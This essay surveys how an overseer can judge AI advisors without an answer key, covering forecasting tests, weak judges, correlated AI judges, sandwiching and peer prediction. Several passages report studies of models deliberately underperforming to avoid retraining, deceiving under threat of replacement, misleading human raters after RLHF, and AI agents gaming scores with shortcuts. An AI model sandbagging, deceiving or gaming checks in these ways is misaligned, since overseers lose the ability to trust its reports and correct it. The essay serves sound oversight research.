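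The test also measures only how much better one forecaster did than the other, so a forecaster can win by long odds and still be wrong. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) illustrates this with a fair coin that decides whether it rains. One forecaster always gives rain a 60% chance and the other always gives it 10%. Both are wrong, but the test will favour the first. The evidence for the first forecaster grows by about 0.49 nats a round, so the odds reach 100 to 1 after roughly ten rounds, sooner than in the catalyst example, where the winner was correct.

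If all the forecasters are ignorant, comparing them doesn't get around the impossibility. As long as the test must rarely reject correct probabilities, each forecaster can produce false forecasts that are likely to pass whatever happens, without coordinating with the others. A test that has to rank them will still rank one of them first. So before relying on a comparison of the eight chemistry candidates, the overseer needs some reason to think that at least one of them knows the subject.

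### An overseer with some knowledge of their own

An overseer who already has rough expectations can act as the second forecaster. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, studied an overseer who starts with beliefs about which probabilities are likely, updates them as outcomes arrive, and makes forecasts from them. To pass, the expert must make forecasts that end up giving the outcomes a higher probability than the overseer's did and that stay sufficiently different from the overseer's.

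Without the second condition, an ignorant expert could make bold forecasts until luck put them ahead, then copy the overseer's forecasts forever to keep the lead. With both conditions, an ignorant expert is certain to fail if the overseer's beliefs are a fair description of the situation. A true expert fails only if the overseer quickly learns the true probabilities without help, in which case the overseer hardly needs an expert.

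Stewart avoids the impossibility by letting true experts fail in some cases. Tests are usually required to make true experts likely to pass whatever the true probabilities are. He considers this hard to justify for an overseer who thinks some possibilities are much more likely than others. His test needs an endless series of outcomes to reach a verdict, so nobody could use it exactly as described. Pomatto identifies the situations in which a test with a finite number of outcomes can also work, and shows that the best tests then compare the forecaster with an imaginary observer who has only general knowledge of the problem.

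A chemistry overseer could do something similar with very little knowledge. If 90% of a laboratory's reactions work, the overseer can check whether a candidate's forecasts are clearly better than those of a dummy forecaster that always gives a 90% chance of success. The comparison would be unfair to a true expert only if every reaction were equally likely to work.

### How far the theorems reach for AI

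The impossibility theorems concern probability forecasts about a single unknown process. In many tests of AI models, each question instead has one fixed answer. A candidate who must say which of the twenty pairs of solutions will turn cloudy can't hedge by saying 50%, and no method of randomizing answers guarantees an ignorant candidate a better chance of passing than plain guessing. The overseer can require definite answers because someone who understands these solutions can give them. For next year's inflation, even the best expert may be able to give only a probability, and a test that required certainty would reject that expert too.

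The theorems are therefore most relevant when people ask AI models for probabilities, such as the chance that a chemical plant will have a serious leak or that a new model will be misused. Even then, the theorems have limits. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the proofs establish that a successful lottery exists without showing how to construct it in practice, and finding one might take more computation than any real forecaster has. Many overseers can also compare several forecasters, or know enough to rule out some of the theories that an ignorant forecaster would need.

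A model can also take tests strategically without planning to deceive anyone. If developers repeatedly train it to score well on a fixed test, training will favour whatever raises the score, including habits that have little to do with knowing the subject. Keeping some tests out of training reduces this problem for the same reason secrecy helps against an ignorant forecaster.

Copying an honest advisor remains the more serious problem because it also affects questions with fixed answers. The advisor only needs to know the subject and be able to tell when lying is safe. More capable models will probably be better at both.

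### Failing on purpose

Advisors may also aim for a low score. A developer might restrict a model that knows too much about dangerous chemistry, or retrain one that does well on a test of some unwanted skill. A model that acts to avoid restriction or retraining has a reason to answer badly. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that leading models can deliberately underperform on tests. When researchers gave models a test and information that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining, some models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so deliberately. These were artificial situations that gave the models an obvious reason to fail, so they don't show how often models underperform in ordinary use.

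Crude underperformance is easy to detect. Someone who guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of scoring 30 or less, so a score that low suggests that the candidate knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful candidate would aim for about 50 and look exactly like someone guessing.

A low score is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than a high score is of knowledge, at least when the candidate can't have seen the answers. This matters to an overseer who chooses a weak model because it seems too limited to do much harm. The overseer can check by briefly training a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions and testing it again. A large jump in the score may mean the model had deliberately underperformed, but an honest model can also improve from this training.

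## What it shows that one model is more capable than another

An overseer who doesn't want to write and mark a test can compare the candidates' scores on an existing one. Suppose model A scored 95% on a published science benchmark and model B scored 90%. The overseer would need separate evidence for each of three further conclusions: that A will be better at this particular chemistry job, that A will still be ahead on questions nobody can check, and that A is more honest. The two scores provide almost no evidence about honesty.

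### Leads that don't carry over to every field

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four question categories.

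Lower down the ranking, the order depended on the category. Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat GPT-6.1 Terra on maths and algorithms, 93% to 87%, but lost to it on vision, 48% to 71%. Leading models have gaps too. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 and lost to another model in seven. A wide lead on a general benchmark is therefore a fair reason to prefer model A for chemistry, but a five-point lead is a fair reason only if the benchmark contains plenty of chemistry of the kind the job requires.

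A single score also may not show how often a model fails on questions it can answer. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 91.2%. When all 16 answers had to be right, the figures were 92.4% and 63.0%. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, so the gap was bound to widen. Single-try accuracy matters for labelling 10,000 separate chemistry answers, because the number of wrong labels depends on it, while a clinic that asks about drug doses every day needs the model to be right every time.

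On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the majority answer removes many of the occasional errors but not the persistent ones, which do more harm in training.

These failure rates are higher than the same models would have on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. Still, the results are a reason not to judge how hard a question is for a model by how hard people find it. Across 19 types of question, those that people found hardest tended to be those that models did best on (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects. An overseer who sees a model solve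 a difficult-looking chemistry problem can't assume that it will solve the simple-looking ones.

### Questions that nobody can check

The overseer can often check easy questions but wants help with hard ones. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, makes the hope that A will stay ahead precise. It gives each candidate a single ability θ and each question a single difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

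1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If A has more ability than B, A is more likely to be right on every question. If A scores 95% and B scores 90% on equally difficult questions, A's odds of being right are 2.1 times B's. At the same ratio, A would be right 68% of the time on harder questions where B is right half the time, and 19% of the time where B is right 10% of the time. In the last case, the overseer should still prefer A, but shouldn't train anything on its labels.

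*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty. Models from a family left out of the fitting also became less accurate with each harder level. This supports the idea that most models find the same questions within a benchmark hard. The paper fitted each benchmark separately, so it doesn't show that one ability covers every field, and the reversal between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.1 Terra suggests that none does. Every question also had a known answer, so even the hardest level may be easier than the questions that worry the overseer.

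An overseer might instead train a labeller on easy questions and hope the skill carries over to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues trained seven fairly small models on one of ten difficulty levels at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the models did worse than with no training. Earlier studies had conflicting results. In one from 2024, training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues think such studies may have been too optimistic because they mostly measured difficulty by human standards, which puts some questions that are hard for models into the easy set.

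The form of the questions may matter more than their difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most ways of training on easy problems improved results on harder problems of the same form. When the same procedure was tested in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Training on labels for simple reactions may therefore help a model with complicated reactions written in the same notation, but do little for the same chemistry described in a laboratory report.

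### Learning from a weaker labeller

Even if none of the eight candidates is good enough, the model that learns from their labels may turn out better than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

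(strong model's accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time. The strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and would reach 90% with correct ones, so it recovers half the gap. Recovering about half the gap was typical when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. Rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Recovery was particularly poor for reward models, which the chemistry labels are meant to train.

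Burns and colleagues explain that the strong model learned a lot in its earlier training, so the labels only need to draw that knowledge out. They warn that this may have made the experiments too easy. The strong model's training data included plenty of text in which people do such tasks well, but no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability. A future model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

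More recent methods close much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to filter out the least trustworthy weak labels. In general knowledge, maths and chess puzzles, models trained on the remaining labels did about as well as models trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on data about which chat answers people prefer, and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days.

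The agents' best method also worked on maths and code, but another that worked on maths failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a full-sized commercial model, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Unlike the chemistry overseer, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned the share of the gap they had recovered. Without those answers, nobody could have distinguished the method that recovered 97% of the gap from one that failed.

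The overseer may also go wrong by choosing the most accurate labeller. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this labeller doesn't always train the best model, because a model picks up some of its labeller's errors and filters out others. In one of their examples, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The overseer can't tell which situation they are in from unlabelled questions, however many there are, but can tell from a limited number of correct labels. The number needed depends on how many labellers the overseer is comparing rather than on how complex the trained model is. The proofs require the trained model's predictions to depend linearly on the labels, which isn't true of ordinary language model training.

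### A judge who knows less than the candidates

An overseer with no answer key may use a weak AI model as the judge. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the overseer scores each advisor by how often it agrees with the judge. If their mistakes are independent, an advisor with accuracy a agrees with a judge of accuracy j with probability

aj + (1 − a)(1 − j)

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. An advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with this judge on 70% of the questions, and one who is right 95% of the time will agree on 72.5%. The judge has cut the gap from 5 points to 2.5. By the earlier formula for comparing two labellers, telling the advisors apart now takes about 5,100 questions each, instead of about 430 with a correct answer key.

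That might be affordable, since an AI judge can mark 5,100 answers cheaply. A greater danger is that the judge's mistakes may not be independent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that AI judges make systematic errors, for instance because they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weak judge can reverse the ranking of models.

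Suppose both advisors correctly answer every question that the judge does. Out of 100 questions, the judge is right on 75, and both advisors agree with it on all of those. On the other 25, an advisor agrees with the judge only when the advisor is also wrong. The 90% advisor is wrong on ten of them, so it agrees with the judge on 85 questions. The 95% advisor is wrong on five, so it agrees on 80. The overseer would choose the weaker advisor, and asking more questions would make the overseer more certain of that choice.

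Evidence that a judge usually agrees with experts doesn't rule this out. If the judge's verdicts are correct at a rate r for every model, it is certain to rank two models correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). AI judges agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. At that rate, the true scores must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

The overseer can correct for the judge's errors with a small amount of ground truth. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge marks many answers and the overseer has a random sample of them checked properly. Suppose the judge passes 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. A laboratory checks a random 300 of the 10,000 and finds that the true pass rate on those is 20 points higher than the judge's. The overseer adds 20 points to the 70% and estimates that the model is right 90% of the time.

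Dorner and colleagues worked out how much checking a judge can save. Let b be the model's true accuracy and g the rate at which the judge's verdicts on that model are correct. Their main theorem states that if

0.5 ≤ g ≤ b

then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores, is at most 0.5. They also prove that no unbiased estimate (one that is correct on average) can get more out of the checked sample than a sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large would give without the judge. With ρ² at most 0.5, that factor is at most two. The 300 checked answers can do the work of 600 at best, even if the judge marks a million more.

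The saving is often smaller. If the 75% judge and the 90% advisor from the example make independent mistakes, ρ² is about 0.11 and the factor is 1.12, so 300 checked answers give as precise an estimate as 336 would without the judge. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

The theorem assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong and that the overseer picks the checked sample at random. It also treats the judge as a black box, using no knowledge of which questions the judge is good at. The limit doesn't hold where judging is much easier than answering, as when a program checks proofs. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. An overseer with no ground truth can't make the correction and would need a method such as peer prediction,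 which researchers have also tried with weak judges.

### Testing a method where experts still exist

An overseer can also test a method of getting answers from AI before relying on it. One way to do this is sandwiching, an experiment Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model by any method they like, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once they are satisfied, the experts grade the result. The researchers use the grades to improve the method, and hope to end up with one that works the first time without experts to correct it.

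Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced the experts. In one task, participants answered exam questions, many on specialised subjects. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, which was too little time to read it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
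| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some of them asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. But the results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each task who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked. Without that feedback, a real overseer would have to decide when a method was good enough.

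The participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, access to the model raised average confidence from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they didn't know enough to challenge them.

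Later results are mixed. Bowman reported in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that people who judged debates about the same kind of story, without reading it, were right 84% of the time. He wanted to move on to the harder questions in GPQA. In the much larger study by Shi and colleagues, help from an AI model barely changed people's accuracy.

A success in sandwiching is evidence that the method works in a field where experts could grade it. The chemistry overseer could test a way of choosing labellers similarly, by applying it in several fields where experts are available and checking whether it picks the candidates they consider best. But each field counts as roughly one trial of the method, however many questions it involves. If the method chooses well in five fields out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. A model might also behave well only in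 fields where it predicts that experts will check its work.

### Approval and honesty

Some comparisons between models rest on which answers people prefer, but training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to reading and programming questions. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often than before. If model A beats model B in a vote among people who can't check the answers, A may only be more persuasive.

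Automatic scores have a similar weakness. In Wen and colleagues' more recent experiments, the AI agents found ways to do well on the maths and coding tasks without solving the intended problem. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct. On the coding task, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often right. Because of these shortcuts, the researchers used neither task to develop methods.

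Even when a model earns a high score honestly, the score isn't evidence that it will be honest elsewhere. Ren and colleagues reported in early 2025 that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. Newer results don't follow such a simple rule. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested nine more recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a warning that missing a deadline could lead to replacement. The researchers counted a model as deceptive if it misrepresented facts it had in front of it, which helps to separate deception from ignorance. For example, a model was deceptive if it claimed to have downloaded a file after an error message showed that the file didn't exist.

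Claude Opus 5 is a much more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5. When there was a reason or opportunity to deceive, Opus did so less often than Haiku in tool-use tasks (36% compared with 67%) but more often in coding tasks (64% compared with 28%). An overseer who knew only which model was more capable could not have predicted either result. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human verdicts in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

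A direct test of honesty can also mislead an overseer if nothing in it tempts the model to deceive. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3% of neutral cases, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5. When given a reason or opportunity to deceive, Grok did so in over 99% of cases and Opus in 83%. The chemistry overseer therefore needs to test candidates under the temptations of the actual job, such as a manufacturer's hope for a favourable label.

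## Agreement and mutual prediction among advisors

An overseer without an answer key can still see which candidates agree with each other, for example that five of the eight chemistry candidates approve an answer and three reject it. Goldman warns that more people agreeing doesn't always mean more evidence, so the five approvals may not outweigh the three rejections. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, hearing it from a thousand followers adds no evidence, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

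Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second opinion does count. Suppose a novice knows that expert X believes a claim, and then learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's opinion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / (chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose two chemists each judge 80% of yes-or-no claims correctly. The first chemist's approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the second chemist makes her mistakes independently, her approval multiplies the odds by 4 again. If she goes along with her colleague 90% of the time whether he is right or wrong, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so her approval adds no evidence. If she reads his reasoning critically, and agrees 90% of the time when he is right but only 60% of the time when he is wrong, the factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her approval still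 adds some evidence even though she has learned from him.

Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists are partly independent, because scientists tend to criticise each other. When experts are divided, though, he doesn't think novices should simply side with the majority, since the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not conclude that novices should believe the creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. Comparing groups in this way takes some knowledge of how each forms its opinions, which an overseer rarely has about AI models.

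### Working out accuracy from agreement

If advisors make their mistakes independently, their rates of agreement reveal how accurate each of them is, even when nobody knows any of the correct answers. Suppose three judges answer thousands of yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions, and each judge is as accurate on those as on the rest. Judges A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%.

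Let a, b and c be their unknown accuracies. By the earlier formula for an advisor and a judge, A and B agree at the rate

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The algebra is easier with x = 2a − 1, y = 2b − 1 and z = 2c − 1, which are 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Twice the agreement rate minus 1 is then simply the product of the two judges' values:

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32, yz = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So x is 0.8, y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, and the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The negative root also fits, but it would mean the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To exclude it, the overseer has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

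In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a general method that handles many judges and more than two possible answers. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then gives the more accurate judges more weight, revises the provisional answers, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

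The usual version of the method assumes that judges make mistakes independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose the overseer has one independent judge who is right 90% of the time and two identical copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. The copies agree with each other 100% of the time and with the independent judge 66% of the time. The same calculation gives x² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 for the independent judge, so x is 0.32. The method therefore estimates that the independent judge is right 66% of the time and that the copies are right 100% of the time.

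The weaker judges don't have to be identical. If their errors have a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the judges always err together, the calculation rates all three judges at 78%. At any higher correlation, it rates the two weaker judges above the stronger one.

A fourth judge can show that the judges aren't all independent, but not which ones share mistakes. Suppose this judge is independent and right 80% of the time, and so agrees with the good judge on 74% of the questions and with the copies on 62%. No set of four independent judges would produce all these rates. Two explanations fit the votes equally well: either the copies share their mistakes, or the copies are always right and the other two judges share theirs.

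*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence for language models. Without it, an overseer can only set bounds on the judges' accuracy. For example, if two judges disagree on 34% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 83%. Perfect agreement sets no bounds, since both judges could be right every time or wrong every time.

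### How independent AI judges are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of dependence, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

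One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. As in Kim and colleagues' study, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this similarity. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but other models will be less likely to detect them.

Different company names are weak evidence that two models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An overseer who consulted both would have learned little from the second. Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation for the match.

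Similarity also affects how AI judges grade. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

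Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such similarity costs a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes for a panel of k judges:

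k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This is close to what Li, Yu and Li found for their panel of 32 judges. At the same average correlation φ, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but 9% of them were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority of people. But the correlation was slightly higher, 0.44, on another test with definite answers.

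Choosing judges from different companies did little to help, since they were only slightly less alike than judges from the same company. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, a little worse than a plain majority vote, though it did slightly better on another dataset. The lower score is unsurprising because, if the two 70% judges from the earlier example had errors correlated at 0.39, the calculation would put their accuracy at 85% and that of the independent 90% judge at 73%.

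The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset, but Kohli needed the correct answers to tell which judge was best. *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests a more practical approach of finding the cases where judges are likely to miss the same false claims and checking their approvals in those cases against outside sources. An overseer who can check only a few answers could do something similar by including some unanimous verdicts, because checking only disputed answers would miss every mistake that all the judges share.

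### Weighting AI judges without an answer key

Several methods from 2026 try to give better judges more weight without using any correct answers. Two of them extend the formula that reward models use to turn a difference between two scores into a probability of preference. They add a number γ for each judge, so that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s(A) − s(B))))

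where s(A) and s(B) are the quality scores of the two answers. A judge with γ near zero is tossing a coin, and one with a high γ nearly always prefers the answer with the higher score. The method looks for the scores and values of γ that best fit all the verdicts together.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a version of this on eight small models that compared summaries of news articles. The weights closely followed each judge's consistency, measured by how rarely it preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. Consistent judges also tended to agree more with human ratings, so the weights improved the combined ranking. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.505, compared with 0.45 for a simple average of the judges' preferences. Gemma-2-9B alone reached 0.504, so the method's main benefit was not having to know in advance which judge was best.

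In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a similar method moved GPT-4 from third place to first in a ranking of older chatbots, which brought the ranking closer to one based on human votes. The paper warns that γ measures how decisively a judge follows the common ranking, not whether the judge is correct. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

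Other methods address some of these problems. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the judges' scores as a mixture of real quality and shared influences, such as a liking for long answers, which reduced errors by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. *AGORA* (2026) reaches a given accuracy with several times fewer questions than the Dawid–Skene method, but according to its impact statement, it inherits any bias that all the judges share. For example, if all eight chemistry candidates learned to ignore side products, their agreement would look like agreement among eight careful chemists.

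### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other advisors' answers. Economists developed it to get people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

In a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues introduced the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4. The obvious but wrong answer is three, the ratio of the two radii. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university admissions test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

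The audience also had to guess what a randomly chosen person in the room would answer. People who know that the answer is four can often guess that others will say three, while people who say three usually expect others to agree. This suggests that a novice can judge that Alice knows more than Bob if she can predict his answer and he can't predict hers.

Someone who wrongly believes that the answer is five, and knows that most people say three, would also pass this test. To exclude such cases, Qiu and colleagues must assume that Alice and Bob share a prior, meaning the same background beliefs before they see any evidence, and that both reason correctly from what they learn. They must also assume that both are honest. Their first attempt to drop the honesty assumption paid people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, but a dishonest participant could do well by making honest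 predictions and answering the puzzle at random.

In the final method, advisors only answer the question, and somebody else makes the predictions. Each round has three roles:

- The source is the advisor whose answer receives a score.
- The target is another advisor, whose answer the source's answer should help to predict.
- The scorer, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer.

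The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Suppose the scorer gives Bob's answer a 25% chance at first and a 50% chance after reading Alice's. Alice scores ln(0.50/0.25), or about 0.69. If her answer is misleading and the probability falls to 10% instead, she scores ln(0.10/0.25), or about −0.92. The method adds up her scores over all the other advisors and all the scorers, then scores each of the other advisors in the same way. Scorers can earn a separate reward for accurate probabilities.

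When the scorer is a language model, a program can calculate the probability that the scorer assigns to the exact text the target wrote, so the model doesn't have to state one. The scorer's prompt contains a few earlier questions with both advisors' answers, then the new question, with or without the source's answer. This method works for long written explanations as well as for multiple-choice answers.

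### What the two theorems guarantee

According to the first theorem, if all the advisors and scorers share a prior, none of them can expect to gain by lying when everyone else is honest. An honest answer gives the scorer the best information the source has about what the target will say, and any other answer can only make the prediction worse on average. The theorem also states that no other stable arrangement would give anyone a higher expected score.

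Some dishonest arrangements can score equally well, though. If every advisor swapped yes and no, and the scorers knew about it, the answers would predict each other just as well as before. In the theorem, "honest" also means only that an advisor reports the answer it privately favours, even if that answer is wrong.

The second theorem allows the priors to differ, as long as they all come independently from the same population and don't differ too much. Let I be the most that one advisor's answer can change the probability of another's, and L the most that two priors can differ about an answer, both measured as logarithms of ratios. If there are K possible answers, the theorem requires at least

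(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

advisors, and at least as many scorers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then expect to gain more than ε by lying.

With I and L both equal to 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 advisors and 1,470 scorers. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem doesn't give the smallest number that works. But it is little help to an overseer with eight candidates, and models trained on overlapping data are hardly independent draws from a population.

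### How well it worked on language models

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then tried to repair it. They collected answers to each question from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. A model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training it on the verdicts of ordinary AI judges worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

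This result is impressive for such a small scorer, but the test was favourable. Three of the four advisors were honest, and the damaged model could already answer the questions before the researchers taught it to deceive. The training that repaired it had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, so it probably restored honesty without adding much knowledge. The chemistry overseer would therefore need candidates who already know chemistry.

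In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested how well scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the gap was over 100 times. The researchers explain that a strong scorer can often work out the answer itself, so the source's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak scorer has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more.

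Peer prediction was much less reliable when the scorer was large compared with the advisors. In a test with advisors of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger scorer, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Reliability also varied by subject. Across different sets of questions, average scores rose with accuracy in biology and physics (correlations of 0.82 and 0.75), were unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02), and fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

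Qiu and colleagues advise trying several scorers on questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but the overseer still needs an answer key. The key can be small, and any field where one is available may do for a first test. But the general-knowledge results are a reason not to assume that a scorer chosen in physics will work in other fields.

### Private knowledge and collusion

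Suppose only one chemist has noticed that a supplier's solvent is contaminated. If reporting this won't help anyone predict the other candidates' answers, the chemist has no incentive to mention it. This is a serious gap, because the overseer may most want to hear from the one advisor who has seen a danger. The suggested remedy is to make the group so large and varied that no advisor can be sure of being the only one who knows something.

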